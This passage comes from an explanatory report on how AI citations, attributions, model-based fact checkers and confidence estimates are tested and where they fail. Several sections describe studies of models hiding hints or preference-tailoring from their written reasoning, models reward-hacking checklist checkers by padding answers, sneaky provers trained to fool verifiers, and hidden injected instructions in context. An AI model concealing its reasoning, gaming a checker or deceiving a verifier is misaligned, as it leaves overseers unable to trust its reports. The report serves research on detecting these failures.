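| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

About one in seven of the baseline model's citations moved on NQ and HAGRID. Khan and Bhuyan apply that figure to Wikipedia questions in general, but including QAMPARI lowers the rate to 145 in 1,123, or about one in eight. The rate is much lower on RAGTruth, and they can't say why, because RAGTruth differs in both passage type and answer length.

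Training on correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The study had a good chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, a rise of three points for R-Search on RAGTruth. Little improvement is to be expected, because an agent that gives the right answer but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward.

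The test shows that matching words partly determine which passage the model cites. It doesn't show that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful, which is how Khan and Bhuyan describe their result. The model may well have used the Ledger article in the first run, even though four words were enough to change the citation in the second. A model could also answer from memory and keep citing the better passage, so a citation that doesn't change isn't necessarily faithful.

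Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may simply have been following instructions when it cited the altered passage. The model had been told to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the altered one did contain some of the answer's words. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

The results are also limited evidence about frontier systems. All four models are small and descend from one 2024 model, and the agents had to use passages they hadn't searched for. Command R+ is larger but also dates from 2024. The test requires no access to a model's internals, so outsiders could run it on any current model that lets them supply the passages, but neither study did so.

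*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers replace a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, and if it gives the original value, it relied on memory. Answers that contain both values or neither are discarded. The test avoids the ambiguity of planted words, but it creates a conflict between passages and memory that the original question didn't have. A model might reject a passage that contradicts a familiar fact and still rely on passages that don't.

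### Removing parts of the context

ContextCite, a method developed by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes text from the context, which is the material a model receives along with the question. In MIT's example, a model reads a Wikipedia article and answers that cacti have spines as a defence against herbivores. If the model relied on the article's sentence about protection from herbivores, removing that sentence should make the answer much less probable.

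Testing every sentence separately would take one run per sentence, so ContextCite removes random groups of them:

1. Software splits the context into sentences and draws random subsets to keep, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go.
2. For each subset, it computes the probability *p* that the model would produce its original statement.
3. It fits a simple formula to the results:

   log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

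   where *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* stayed and 0 if it went.
4. The weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's influence on the statement.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Removing a sentence with a weight of 4.4 could lower the probability of the statement from 90% to 10%. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

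Random removal also helps when sources repeat the same information. If both the inspection report and the minutes give the deck's capacity, removing either one alone might not change the answer, so both would seem irrelevant. Random subsets sometimes leave out both, so the formula can divide the influence between them.

To test the weights, Cohen-Wang's team removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's probability fell. On two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, including one that scored sentences by their similarity to the answer. Llama-3-8B also distinguished its own right answers from wrong ones better when given only the sentences ContextCite ranked most influential than when given the whole context. When an attacker hid instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential part more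 than 95% of the time.

The method needs dozens of extra model runs per answer and access to the model's probabilities. It can also go wrong when sentences depend on each other. For example, "It can carry 180 kilonewtons" means little after the software removes the sentence that identifies "it". Low influence is also ambiguous for well-known facts, because a model that could have answered from memory will still give the answer a high probability without the source, even if it used the source in the original run.

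### How a small model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the internal components that produce a citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked each question twice, once with a relevant document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant one. They chose cases in which the model cited the relevant document but not the irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, which copies the internal values of one component from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed how likely the model was to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence.

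The process started with matching names. The model's early layers marked "Uganda" in the question if the word also appeared in the document. Changing the internal values at that word could restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Later layers combined this signal with others. Disrupting a single middle-layer component could remove more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring one alone typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

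Van Dort and Heuss found that the internal values at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the model's decision to cite a document. One would expect them to be central if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. When they amplified the citation-promoting components by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with a negligible effect on its answers. So a developer might be able to make a model cite more often without making its answers depend any more on the sources.

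The experiment may exaggerate the role of name matching. The irrelevant documents were random facts about other subjects, so names were enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A document that discusses Uganda without naming its capital would have been a harder test. Van Dort and Heuss also studied only one model. They didn't map how it produces its answers, so they can't rule out that answering and citing share components.

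### Tracing an answer to training data

When a model answers from memory, the source is somewhere in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all the training data of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, covering 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, so the tool can find the longest match for part of an answer much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

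In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data, and the user could follow a link to the original web page.

A match proves that those words were in the training data, but not that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the fact from many other pages with different wording. It also doesn't prove that the document supports the answer, because a page can quote a sentence to dispute it. Liu and colleagues warn against both interpretations.

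The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because small changes in wording can prevent exact matching from finding the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did badly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name split the text into short fragments that many documents shared. Exact matching also reveals little about judgments. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which used OLMoTrace on moral questions, 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision. Some of this difference must be because decisions are short, but the matches still don't explain the verdict.

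Influence functions address the causal question directly by estimating which training examples most affected an output. They do this using gradients, which describe how small changes to a model's parameters affect its performance on an example. Liu and colleagues consider them effective on a small scale but too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. Outsiders usually can't use either method on commercial models, because companies often keep their training data private.

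### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. This reasoning is also generated text and can omit things that affected the answer, so even if it discusses the inspection report, that doesn't prove the model used the report.

Researchers use hints to test for omissions. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, cited in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

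Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. This isn't good evidence that newer models acknowledge hints more often, because DeepSeek-R1 also had a higher rate than in the earlier study, at 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Changing only the scoring method moved Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68% to 99%.

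Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those that referred to an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. A rough keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for one option, so the models had little reason to mention the hint in the final answer. Either way, a product that hides the reasoning from its users removes much of the evidence that the model used a hint.

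*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for the suggested option, and those arguments might then determine its answer. Reasoning that gives only the arguments would be incomplete, but its steps would be real. So reasoning that never mentions the inspection report is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. A detailed discussion of the report is better evidence that it did, though still not proof.

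How information reaches a model also affects what the model discloses in its reasoning. This matters for citations because retrieved documents usually arrive through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested subjects, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool call's result. When an answer followed the user's preference, a judge model checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

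All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the text came from a tool than from a message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when they received a summary. Even the newest models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, showed both gaps, although GLM 5.2 had the smallest gap between messages and tools. The study included no closed frontier models.

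Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model tailored its answer without recording the decision:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, the rate of unrecorded tailoring is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in this rate between preferences in the user's message and preferences from a tool by at most seven percentage points. Asking them to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models. For Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring became more common when the preference was in the user's message, not because it became rarer when the preference came from a tool.

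## Checking claims with a second model

A deep research report can contain hundreds of claims, and even a patient reader will check only a few of them. Developers therefore often have a second model check the claims. Several of the citation studies described above also relied on such checkers, so the checkers' mistakes affect those results.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Most checkers work in five steps:

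1. A model splits the answer into claims, each containing one piece of information.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, so "It can carry 180 kilonewtons" becomes "The footbridge deck can carry 180 kilonewtons".
3. Software looks for evidence, either in a fixed collection of documents or on the web.
4. A judge model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. A program combines the verdicts into a score or marks the doubtful sentences.

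*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) made this approach popular. It scores a text by the fraction of its claims that are supported. The paper's automated version estimated this score with an error below 2%, but individual verdicts can be wrong much more often because wrong approvals and wrong rejections partly cancel out in the overall score.

*FActScore* acknowledges that its score measures precision but not recall. A biography with 24 supported claims out of 30 scores 80%, while a biography consisting of one supported claim scores 100%. Later measures therefore also reward detail. One sets a target of *K* supported claims, defines recall as supported claims divided by *K*, capped at 1, and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With a target of 20, the longer biography scores 0.89 and the shorter one about 0.10.

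SAFE, a 2024 method, extended the approach beyond biographies. It rewrites vague references, discards claims that are irrelevant to the question and sends a series of queries to Google, then judges each claim from the search snippets. VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm and has no relevance check, because its developers thought SAFE's check discarded too many good claims. But Amatya, Setty and colleagues found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, because those models had been getting credit for true but irrelevant claims.

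Splitting can also change what a sentence means. Suppose the council's model writes, "The deck can carry 180 kilonewtons, provided that the council clears the blocked drains." A splitter might produce "The deck can carry 180 kilonewtons" and "The drains are blocked", which drops the condition. A strict judge may then reject an accurate sentence, while a lenient one may approve a stronger claim than the model made. Splitting can also drop a causal claim. If the model writes that the deck corroded because the drains were blocked, both halves can be true even if salt caused the corrosion.

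How often splitting a text into claims makes them wrong or unclear probably depends on the text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 split claims by hand. Only one misstated the original answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But the answers were biographies and similar factual descriptions, which contain fewer conditions than an engineering report. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues avoided the problem by checking whole sentences in the context of the full report. This preserves the conditions, but a sentence fails if any part of it fails, so the result doesn't show which part is wrong.

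### How accurate the checkers are

Huang's team tested checkers on 621 sentences from deep research reports in five fields. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report, searches for relevant documents, summarises them and generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. It repeats the search if the evidence is insufficient. The team also adapted GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, for checking.

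The last two columns below follow from the precision and recall that Huang and colleagues published. All the checkers used GPT-4.1 except in the last row.

| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 77% | 63% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% |

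About 61% of the sentences were supported, so a program that approved everything would have been more accurate than SAFE and VeriScore. Those two checkers reject a claim when the snippets they retrieve don't confirm it, so they reject most of the unsupported claims but also more than half of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake and accepts sources that are on the right topic but don't confirm the claim.

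How a checker searches and reads mattered more than which model it used. When both used GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval was 27.5 points more accurate than SAFE, while replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added less than four points.

DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this test because it had helped produce the labels used to score it. Experts labelled the sentences, then reviewed objections from three checking agents, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval. On two older datasets, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, its verdicts matched the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. Huang's team re-examined the disagreements and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. But reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the score, because it misses cases where the checker and the label were both wrong.

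The experts had doctoral-level training and worked on reports in their own specialities, but at first they judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims with known answers correctly. The researchers had planted an error in about four fifths of those claims, so the low score mostly reflects errors that the experts missed. After three rounds of reviewing the agents' objections, the experts' accuracy reached 90.9%. However, when an expert was right and the agent was wrong, the expert switched to the wrong answer about one time in six.

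Human graders also disagree with one another, as they did in the study of claim smoothing, so a checker's agreement with them is hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with people who graded medical and science answers against checklists. The models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to both possible verdicts. Earlier studies reported a range of agreement between human graders that includes these scores, so the models may agree with a grader about as well as a second grader would.

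### What a flag means

A reader who sees a flag wants to know how likely the claim is to be false. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and a checker flags 80 of the false claims and 90 of the 900 true ones, which is close to DeepFact-Eval's performance. Of its 170 flags, 80 (47%) are correct. Of the 830 claims it passes, 20 are false, so the error rate falls from 10% among all claims to 2.4% among those that pass.

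More than half of the flags are wrong because true claims outnumber false ones nine to one. If a better writer made only ten false claims in 1,000, the same checker would catch eight of them and wrongly flag 99 true claims. Fewer than one flag in 13 would then be right, and readers would soon ignore them. At SAFE's error rates, a checker would raise about 615 flags on the original 1,000 claims, and only 13% of them would be right.

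### Shared blind spots

These calculations assume that the checker catches the same share of false claims whatever caused the error. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 false claims come from an outdated table in both models' training data. The checker catches none of those 60 and 80% of the other 40, or 32 in total. It still wrongly flags 90 true claims. Only 26% of its flags are right, and 68 false claims remain among the 878 claims it passed, an error rate of 7.7%.

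Models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

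A model acting as a judge favours models like itself because they share its mistakes. Kim's team used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

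Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, which of two responses was better. They measured how far the judges' errors coincided with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is roughly

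*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In up to 28% of simulated comparisons between two sets of responses, treating every vote as independent evidence produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each pair of responses counted once.

Frontier models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. On one dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

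Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this correlation, because three good judges will all be marked wrong when the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little effect on the correlation among the small models. But those models were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference. Frontier models make few errors, so bad labels could account for a larger share of them.

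In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge. The data can't show whether this overlap came from shared training, or from unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

Hossain's team added five small models to six frontier models, which raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and a vote among just the three frontier models from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed group did best, at 71.3%. So checking with a model from a different family is worth trying, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard.

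A person can find out whether the checker has a blind spot by reviewing a random sample of the claims it passed. Reviewing only the flagged claims would miss the problem. In a sample of 100 passed claims, the reviewer should find two or three false ones if the checker works as well as in the original example, and about eight if it shares the writer's outdated table.

Human review is also useful where two checkers disagree. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, resolving a quarter of the conflicts between the labels and the agents in each round brought accuracy on the test claims to 76.2% after three rounds, while resolving three quarters brought it to 89.5%, almost as high as resolving them all. But when the expert and the agent were both wrong at the start, the expert's answer stayed wrong in every case.

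### Training a model against a checker

Developers also use checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the checker gives some bad answers high scores, the model tends to learn to produce them.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on medical and science questions. Each question had a checklist, and a checker gave credit for each item it judged the answer to satisfy. Every 25 training steps, the researchers had three frontier models recheck the items for which the trained model had just begun to receive credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

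With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, only about 10% of the checker's verdicts on medical items were unjustified credits. The first measure is a share of new credits and the second a share of all verdicts, but the gap shows why a checker's error rate on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its reliability as a training target. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much better checker, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

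About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part requirement, and another fifth to answers that only discussed the right topic. A checker that makes these errors would probably also approve the council's 180-kilonewton figure without the condition about the drains.

A better checker also can't make up for a bad checklist. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The checklists mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, so a model could score higher by adding more.

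The same problem affects training for factual accuracy. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for this, but none fully matched its published results. They then applied all five to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Apart from two results on long answers, none improved significantly on the original model in any of four tests.

One of the methods based most of its reward on *S* / (1 + *T*), where *T* is the number of claims and *S* the number supported. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.82, and one with 90 out of 100 scores 0.89, so padding raises the score even when precision stays the same. After this training, 36% of the model's biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question. Another method, which used short reference answers, reduced long answers to a single word. These results don't show whether the methods can work at full scale, partly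 because the model that padded its biographies was trained for only a tenth of the steps used in the original study.

### Prover-verifier training

Developers can also train the model that writes answers to make them easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to follow. As training for correctness alone went on, human contractors with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

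Their alternative used a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. As a helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that do so.
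3. The researchers add the new solutions to the training data and train a fresh verifier on them.

Training on the sneaky solutions exposes each new verifier to the tricks that fooled earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an ideal version of the game reaches equilibrium only if the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every incorrect one from any prover. Real training has no such guarantee, so they tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers to fool them. Later verifiers took longer to fool. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack for the full 8,000 training steps allowed, while those with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fourth round.

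A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. Training also became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power.

The contractors also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately after it had gone through more rounds of training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. But the prover solved only 60% of the problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved 80%. Kirchner's team called this gap a "legibility tax".

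In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that it is easier to check, while keeping the same answer. With small models, this combination solved 56.9% of the problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original method.

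The rewritten solutions were shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could judge them more accurately. This matters because the solver was wrong 43% of the time, and the translator rewrites its wrong solutions too. The training penalised convincing versions of wrong answers, but a tidy wrong solution could still be harder for a person to catch than a messy one. Both studies also needed problems with known answers, which the questions people ask a research agent rarely have.

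### Whether a model's check counts as verification

There is a strong case that checking claims with a second model isn't verification. Unlike the programs that check formal proofs, the second model isn't sound. It can accept a false claim, and nobody can prove a limit on how often it will do so with new material. If it makes the same errors as the model that wrote the claim, its approval may add almost no evidence. It can also make mistakes on questions that ordinary software answers exactly, such as whether a quotation appears in a document.

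Defenders of model checkers can accept these objections and still point out that, in the example of 1,000 claims, errors were rarer among the passed claims than in the original answers, even when the checker had a serious blind spot. A sensible system would use ordinary software to check links, quotations and sums, a model to judge whether sources support the claims, and people to review the flagged claims and a random sample of the rest. The sample lets the operator estimate how often passed claims have been wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that any given claim is correct.

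The critics are right that approval from a single, unaudited checker deserves little trust. The defenders have the better argument about layered systems, as long as the audits continue when the writer, the checker or the type of question changes. The amount of checking will often depend on cost. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 costs about $1.16 per claim, or nearly $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking ten claims at a time cuts the cost of that report to about $63, but accuracy falls from 83.4% to 76.3%.

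## Confidence estimates: how they are made, scored and trained

Checking all 300 claims in a deep research report with a second model can cost hundreds of dollars. Confidence estimates could help a reader decide which claims to check first. A confidence estimate is a number from 0 to 1, or a percentage, offered as the probability that an answer is correct. Some estimates cost almost nothing to produce, but they help only if they track how often the answers are right.

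### Four ways to get a number

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software can use these probabilities as a confidence estimate with almost no extra computation. On a multiple-choice question, the estimate is the probability of the letter the model picks. Free text is harder to score because the same answer can be worded in several ways. If the council's model divides its probability among "180 kN", "180 kilonewtons" and "about 180 kN", each wording gets a low probability, even if the model would almost never give a different figure. Token probabilities also measure how likely the text is, so a popular myth can get a higher probability than an obscure truth. Outsiders often can't use the method because many companies restrict access to the probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

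Early results made token probabilities look promising. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched their accuracy fairly well. They also showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true, and used the probability of the word "True" as a confidence score. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before the training that turned it into an assistant, and clearly less well afterwards. These results are weak evidence about current reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. If the chain of thought concludes that the answer is B, the model will usually give the letter B a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

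A user can instead ask the model how sure it is, which works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the answer. But the reply is generated text, like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training text shows a model how people express certainty, but not how often such statements are justified. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

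Models also tend to use only a few distinct confidence values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three small open models answered each question in a mathematics training set ten times. Stated confidence was below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and it clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

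Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Simple counting fails when the model words the same answer differently, so Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced a measure called semantic entropy in 2023. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
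3. A program computes the entropy, *H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*, where *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*.

Suppose the council's model answers ten times. Seven answers give the deck's capacity as 180 kilonewtons in various wordings, two give 200 and one gives 150. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have had the highest entropy possible for three samples, correctly indicating that the answers were unreliable.

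Drawing ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as drawing one, plus the compute needed to compare them, which is reasonable for a short answer and prohibitive for a research report. A more serious limitation is that sampling can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If an outdated table in the training data lists the capacity as 200 kilonewtons, all ten answers may be 200. The entropy will then be zero, and more samples from the same model won't reveal the mistake. DeepSeek-V3's miscounts of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" varied, so sampling would have shown some disagreement, but never the correct answer.

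A probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers collect answers that they have already marked right or wrong, record the activations *h* at a fixed point such as the end of each answer, and fit a small formula, typically

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

where the fit chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Running the probe costs almost nothing, but fitting it requires marked answers and access to the model's internals. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe of this kind was well calibrated on average over four sets of factual questions on which the model's stated confidence was much too high. The paper adds that the probe's ability to rank answers mainly reflects which questions the model knows. A probe may therefore do much worse at telling a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.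 It also has no access to the world. If the activations look the same for a fact the model learned correctly and one it learned from the outdated table, the probe will give both the same score.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

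Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers at 90% confidence, of which four are right, and five at 60%, of which two are right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15

The Brier score takes each answer separately. It squares the difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squares:

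Brier = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

Lower is better for both scores. The one wrong answer at 90% confidence contributes more than a third of the Brier total, because squaring gives confident mistakes much more weight.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

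The table compares these scores with those from two other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers.

| Confidence in the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five, 60% for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the two numbers are lowered to match the results. Developers make this adjustment using held-out questions. It can correct the scale, but it doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. In the last row, every answer gets the model's average accuracy. Calibration error is zero, but the number is useless for deciding which answer to check, and the Brier score is worse as a result.

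In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of a method called CoCA to train a 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence before answering. On mathematics problems, its ECE was only 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.142 it would have received for stating its average accuracy, 82.8%, as its confidence in every answer.

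Another weakness of ECE is that overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out, so the result depends on how many bins the researcher chooses. The Brier score needs no bins, but it tends to fall when the questions get easier. It is fairer to compare the score with *a*(1 − *a*), which a model with accuracy *a* would get by assigning confidence *a* to every answer.

### Calibration of current models

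ConfidenceBench applies these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions cover spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, single words from famous books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered each question once, also stating a probability. The last column of the table below is *a*(1 − *a*).

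| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

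Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than it would have by stating its average accuracy every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, but Claude was right less often, so its confidence was more informative. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, while newer models were not always better than older ones.

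The mix of questions makes the models that did well look better than they are. A model can do well by recognising that nobody could know the colour of a kiosk and stating 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Recognising that a question is unanswerable is easier than recognising an error in its own engineering calculation. The results also cover only models from early 2026 or before.

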